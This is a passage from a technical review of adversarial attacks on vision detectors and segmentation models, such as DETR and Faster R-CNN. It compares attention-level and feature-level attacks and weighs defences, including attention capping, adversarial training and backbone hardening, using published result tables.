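Only detectors with attention can fail because their attention is corrupted, but CNN detectors have parts that DETR lacks, and attackers exploit those too. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. The R-AP attack lowers the scores of these proposals and distorts their shapes. In Yahn and colleagues' table, it reduces Faster R-CNN to 4.78 mAP on VOC while changing each pixel value by at most about 21 levels. Many CNN detectors also have a final step that removes duplicate boxes. The Daedalus attack makes the predicted boxes overlap less, so this step no longer filters them and the output fills with false detections.

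These attacks work on intermediate predictions. Attacks on the features themselves more closely resemble attention corruption, and researchers have long used them on CNNs. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes one for YOLOv3. The attacker runs two copies of the detector, one on the original image and one on the altered version. In a hidden layer, the attacker scales the coordinates of the object, such as a stop sign, to the size of each feature map to find the object there. The attack averages each filter's values in that region and uses the averages to push the altered object's features away from the original ones, so that later layers receive the wrong information. Attention corruption likewise selects the tokens inside an object's box and changes what the network computes there.

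An attacker can also target the backbone without using the rest of the detector. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) uses PGD to maximize the angle between a backbone's feature vectors for the clean and attacked images. This requires only the backbone's weights, not classes, boxes or attention. Many detectors start from public backbones, so such weights are often easy to get.

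Attacking internal features can also have an advantage over attacking outputs in CNNs. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) starts with an ordinary adversarial image and measures how it has changed a chosen feature map. It then adjusts the image to push the features further in roughly that direction, and the result fools more of the other networks. The paper suggests this works because a fixed limit on pixel changes doesn't directly limit the change in an intermediate layer, so there may be room to do more damage there without making the noise more visible. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) modelled how each class's features are distributed in each layer of a CNN classifier and attacked those distributions. Their results were the best at the time for making an unseen ImageNet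 classifier output a class of the attacker's choice.

Both of those studies concern transfer between classifiers, so they don't predict how well a feature attack with full access would work against a detector. In the nearest detector result, Lu and colleagues made Faster R-CNN collapse almost completely by flattening a feature map in a different CNN. If flattening ordinary features can do that to a CNN detector, DETR's collapse when an attacker flattens its attention is weak evidence of a flaw in attention. Corrupting any layer that the output depends on could have the same effect.

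The corner patches are better evidence for a distinct route, because most of their damage to distant objects depended on a single token. In a CNN, a patch's influence normally has to spread through overlapping local filters. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that this locality makes two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN more robust to local changes. However, background patches can harm CNN detectors too, and one attack in their survey uses them to create false detections.

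Lovisotto and colleagues tested only DETR models in their detection experiment, so it can't show how much further a patch reaches through attention than through convolutions. That comparison would require running the same experiment, with the same number of steps, on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. Short runs wouldn't be enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the DPatch attack removed only 6.4% of Faster R-CNN's score in ten steps, but DPatch's designers had used between 1,000 and 200,000 steps.

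## Tests of repairs

A repair can help show what was wrong with a model. If limiting attention restores most of the lost accuracy, the attack probably worked through attention. The evidence for this is weaker if hardening the backbone works just as well. The published evidence doesn't allow a direct comparison in detectors, because the main test of an attention repair used segmentation models, and the main study of backbone hardening tested detectors only against output-level attacks.

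### Capping attention in segmentation models

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, modified the attention layers of segmentation models. Before the softmax, their repair squashes each logit $z$ into a limited range:

$$z' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z}{1+|z|} + 1\right)\log\left((N-1)\,\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

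Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$, set to 0.3, is the most weight a single token can receive. The repair also sets each attention weight to zero with probability one half, during both training and inference.

The squashing usually limits a token to much less than 30% of the weight. Suppose 600 tokens all have a logit of 0 and an attacker raises one of them to 8. Ordinary attention would give that token 83% of the weight, while the repaired version would give it 1.9%. However, the cap applies to each token separately. Yuan and colleagues mostly used patches of 150×150 pixels, which would cover about 80 tokens of 16×16 pixels. If all 80 had a logit of 8, together they would still get about 65% of the weight.

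In most tests, the attacker tried to make the model output a false label map. One kind of map replaced each class in the image with a class that wasn't there, and the other consisted of stripes of absent classes. The score is the overlap between the model's output and the false map, so a low score is good for the defender. These are the results for a version of Attention-Fool that Yuan and colleagues adapted to segmentation:

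| Segmentation model | Swapped classes, no repair | Swapped classes, repaired | Stripes, no repair | Stripes, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 55.2 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 24.0 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | 80.9 | 57.0 | 88.7 | 57.3 |
| SeMask with Swin | 29.6 | 17.2 | 28.1 | 15.2 |

The repair lowers the score on clean images by about one point or less. Nearly all the benefit comes from the squashing. Against DAG, an output-level attack, squashing alone lowered SegFormer's score for swapped classes from 49.3 to 34.1, while random dropping alone lowered it only to 46.8.

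The repair is much better at stopping the attacker from choosing the output than at restoring the correct one. Yuan and colleagues also measured pixel accuracy, the percentage of pixels labeled correctly, under DAG. For a ResNet-50 with an added global attention block, the repair cut the overlap with the swapped classes from 40.4 to 14.6, but raised pixel accuracy only from 9.1% to 25.6%, compared with 80.2% on clean images. SegFormer's pixel accuracy rose from 7.6% to 13.9%.

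Temperature scaling, the flattening defence from image classifiers, was less effective than squashing in nearly every case. On UPerNet with DeiT, it lowered the score for swapped classes from 79.2 to 75.1, while squashing and dropping together lowered it to 51.7.

Comparing segmentation models gives some further support to the attention account. Under the same attack, PoolFormer, which keeps a transformer's general layout but replaces attention with local averaging, scored 9.6, close to the 7.0 of a plain convolutional model. But both models also carry information over shorter distances within the image. A corner patch needs some way to affect the rest of the image, and a long-range connection without attention weights might work just as well.

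### Whether the attacks were strong enough

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence that hasn't been tested against one may only appear to work because it disrupts a particular attack. For example, the developers of AARD, a defence for object detectors, reported that it gave SSD, a CNN detector, an average precision of 41.5 under attack. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* reran the test with the same noise budget but smaller PGD steps, and the score dropped to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. AARD relied on a network to recognise attacked images, but the network only recognised large changes.

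Yuan and colleagues tested their repair against an attacker who knows about it. To handle the repair's random dropping, they used an attack that averages its objective over random variations. They also added two attention objectives to the DAG attack, one that raises the variance of the attention weights and one that raises the patch's share of those weights.

These adaptive attacks were weak. On the repaired SegFormer with swapped classes, plain DAG scored 33.7, while the two extended versions scored 30.8 and 31.2. An attacker can always give the extra objective a weight of zero, so a well-tuned adaptive attack should do at least as well as the original. Both extra objectives use attention weights after the softmax, where gradients are often tiny. The squashing shrinks these gradients further, multiplying them by about 0.03 at a logit of 8 with 600 tokens.

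The adapted Attention-Fool uses logits and so avoids the softmax, but it may be weaker than the original. Its published formula leaves out the rescaling of queries and keys, and without that rescaling the original loss made the attack on a classifier much less effective. On the unrepaired SegFormer, it scored 55.2, about the same as the 54.7 for PGD without any attention loss. The repair also helped almost as much against PGD, lowering its scores for swapped classes by 30% to 37%, compared with 30% to 42% for Attention-Fool. It therefore isn't clear that the repair blocks anything specific to an attention loss.

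The strongest attack on all three repaired models was AutoAttack, a combination of four standard methods. It scored 39.1 on SegFormer, compared with 58.4 before the repair. One of the four methods uses random search and needs no gradients, so the improvement is less likely to come only from gradients the attacker can't follow. I think AutoAttack's scores are the best available estimate of what the repair achieves, though an attack that combined AutoAttack with properly scaled attention logits might do better.

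### Adversarial training helps about as much

Adversarial training doesn't single out attention. At each training step, it changes the images to raise the model's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Yuan and colleagues compared their repair with DDC-AT, an adversarial training method for segmentation, on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. Here the attacker used a 100×100 patch and only wanted wrong labels, so the score is the overlap with the *true* labels and a high score is good:

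| Segmentation model | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Attention repair | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with global attention | 76.1 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| SegFormer | 78.6 | 23.6 | 32.7 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| SeMask with Swin | 79.1 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 52.4 |
| UPerNet with Swin | 78.9 | 35.6 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

The attention repair recovers between 16% and 32% of the lost score. Adversarial training recovers about the same but takes roughly three times as long to train, which gives the repair a practical advantage. The last column is more relevant to the cause of the loss. On SegFormer, each defence adds about 9 points, but the two together add only 10. If they fixed separate weaknesses, the combined gain should be closer to 18. Adversarial training may teach these models to resist the same capture of attention that the repair limits, or both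 defences may protect the pixels that are easiest to protect.

Together, the two defences recover less than 40% of the lost score on every model. Restoring the attacked token in DETR recovered a much larger share, but it also removed the token's harmful content. The cap leaves that content in place and still lets the patch's many tokens split the attention among themselves.

Lovisotto and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers suggesting that adversarially trained vision transformers are about as robust as CNNs trained the same way. That work also found that a fast version of adversarial training could fail badly on transformers.

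### Hardening the backbone of a detector

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* applied adversarial training to DN-DETR, a faster-training variant of DETR, and to two CNN detectors, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. One version of each detector started from an ordinary backbone, and the other from a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. In both versions, adversarial training on COCO then updated the whole detector, including DN-DETR's attention layers.

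The attack was 20 steps of PGD on the class loss with a budget of 4/255, half the budget of the attention attack by Jayasundara and colleagues. The table gives average precision, counting a box as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5:

| Detector | Ordinary training: clean | Attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Attacked | With hardened backbone: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
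| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 0.2 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 49.1 | 27.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 0.1 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 1.4 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |

Changing only the backbone's starting weights raised DN-DETR's score under attack by 9.3 points and also improved its score on clean images. The hardened detector still scores about 13 points lower on clean images than one trained ordinarily.

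With the same training, the transformer detector, DN-DETR, was about as robust as the two CNN detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Changing the backbone had more effect than changing the type of detector. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, raised scores under attack by between 4 and 7 points, to 32.0 for DN-DETR, 32.4 for Faster R-CNN and 31.7 for FCOS. In DN-DETR, the backbone and the detector-specific modules have similar numbers of parameters (about 23 and 20 million), so size doesn't explain why the backbone matters more.

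The study also cut DN-DETR's encoder from six layers to three and made the ConvNeXt backbone deeper. DN-DETR's score under attack rose by 0.8 points, from 32.0 to 32.8. Because both changes were made together, this doesn't isolate the effect of removing attention. But Faster R-CNN gained 0.9 points and FCOS gained 1.6 from a deeper backbone and a narrower detection head. If encoder attention were a major weakness under this attack, removing half of the encoder's layers should have given DN-DETR a larger gain than the other two detectors.

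Attacks on the adversarially trained detectors also transferred more easily between models with the same backbone than between models with different ones. This fits the pattern in ordinary detectors, where the damage from transferred noise varied more with the backbone than with the detector family. It suggests that the ensemble defence Nazeri and colleagues propose should combine different backbones, not just different kinds of detector.

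Attention could still be vulnerable despite these results. The backbone comes before the attention layers, so if a hardened backbone keeps the noise out of the tokens, it protects those layers even if they are fragile. A smaller experiment in the study, on a ResNet-50 classifier, illustrates how much the order matters. Adversarial training of only the earlier half of the network left 38.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 9.9% for only the later half.

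All the attacks on these detectors were output-level, and according to Lovisotto and colleagues' theory, such attacks tend to miss the weakness in attention. An attention-level attack on the hardened DN-DETR would be a more useful test. If it did much more damage than the class-loss attack with the same budget, attention would have a weakness that backbone hardening doesn't remove. The study's code and trained models are public, so the test needs no new training if the hardened DN-DETR is among them.

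### Attention with a bounded rate of change

Kim and colleagues propose a more fundamental repair, which they tested only on a language model. Their L2 attention replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key:

$$z_{ij} = -\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

It also uses the same learned matrix for queries and keys. With both changes, and an extra linear step applied to the values, the layer has a Lipschitz constant for all inputs, which dot-product attention lacks.

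The new formula would also make a sink token harder to create. A long key no longer has an advantage, because the squared distance penalizes length. Each token's query now equals its own key, so the token's logit with itself is 0, the highest possible value. No other token can receive more weight than the token gives itself, so a single attacked token can take at most half of another token's attention. Several tokens under a larger patch could still take most of it together.

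A finite Lipschitz constant can still be very large. With 600 tokens and 32 numbers per head, as in DETR, the bound for one layer is about 74 multiplied by the norms of its weight matrices. If those norms multiplied to 1, six layers with their residual connections would have a combined bound of $75^6$, or about 180 billion, even without the feed-forward layers. To get a useful guarantee, Kim and colleagues divide the attention output by its bound, so that the attention branch changes more slowly than its input.

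They measured the cost on character-level text prediction, where a lower loss is better:

| Attention in the language model | Loss with 2 layers | 6 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2, shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

With six layers, as in DETR's encoder, L2 attention barely raises the loss, while dividing by the bound raises it by about 8%. Adding layers removes most of that increase. At the fixed learning rate used in this test, the dot-product model failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained with 18. These losses can't be converted into mAP, and Kim and colleagues studied training and invertibility, not adversarial attacks.

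### Repairs against faint noise

Apparently no one has published a test of any defence against the imperceptible attention corruption described by Jayasundara and colleagues, in detectors or elsewhere. Repairs designed for patches may not work against it. A cap on attention stops one token from receiving too much weight, but dispersion, their most effective attack on DETR, spreads the weights evenly. A cap doesn't prevent this and also pushes the weights towards evenness. In DINO, the attacker could also still move the sampled points, which a cap on the weights wouldn't prevent.

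Training DETR with squashed attention logits could still help show whether dispersion noise does its damage through attention or through the tokens' features. The detector would learn to work with flatter attention, so flattening it completely would change less. If the noise still reduced mAP to around 1 while the attention weights barely moved, most of the damage would have to come through the features. If the detector kept much of its mAP, attention would seem the more likely cause, provided that ordinary PGD on classes and boxes still broke the same model. Otherwise, the new training might simply have made the whole detector more robust.
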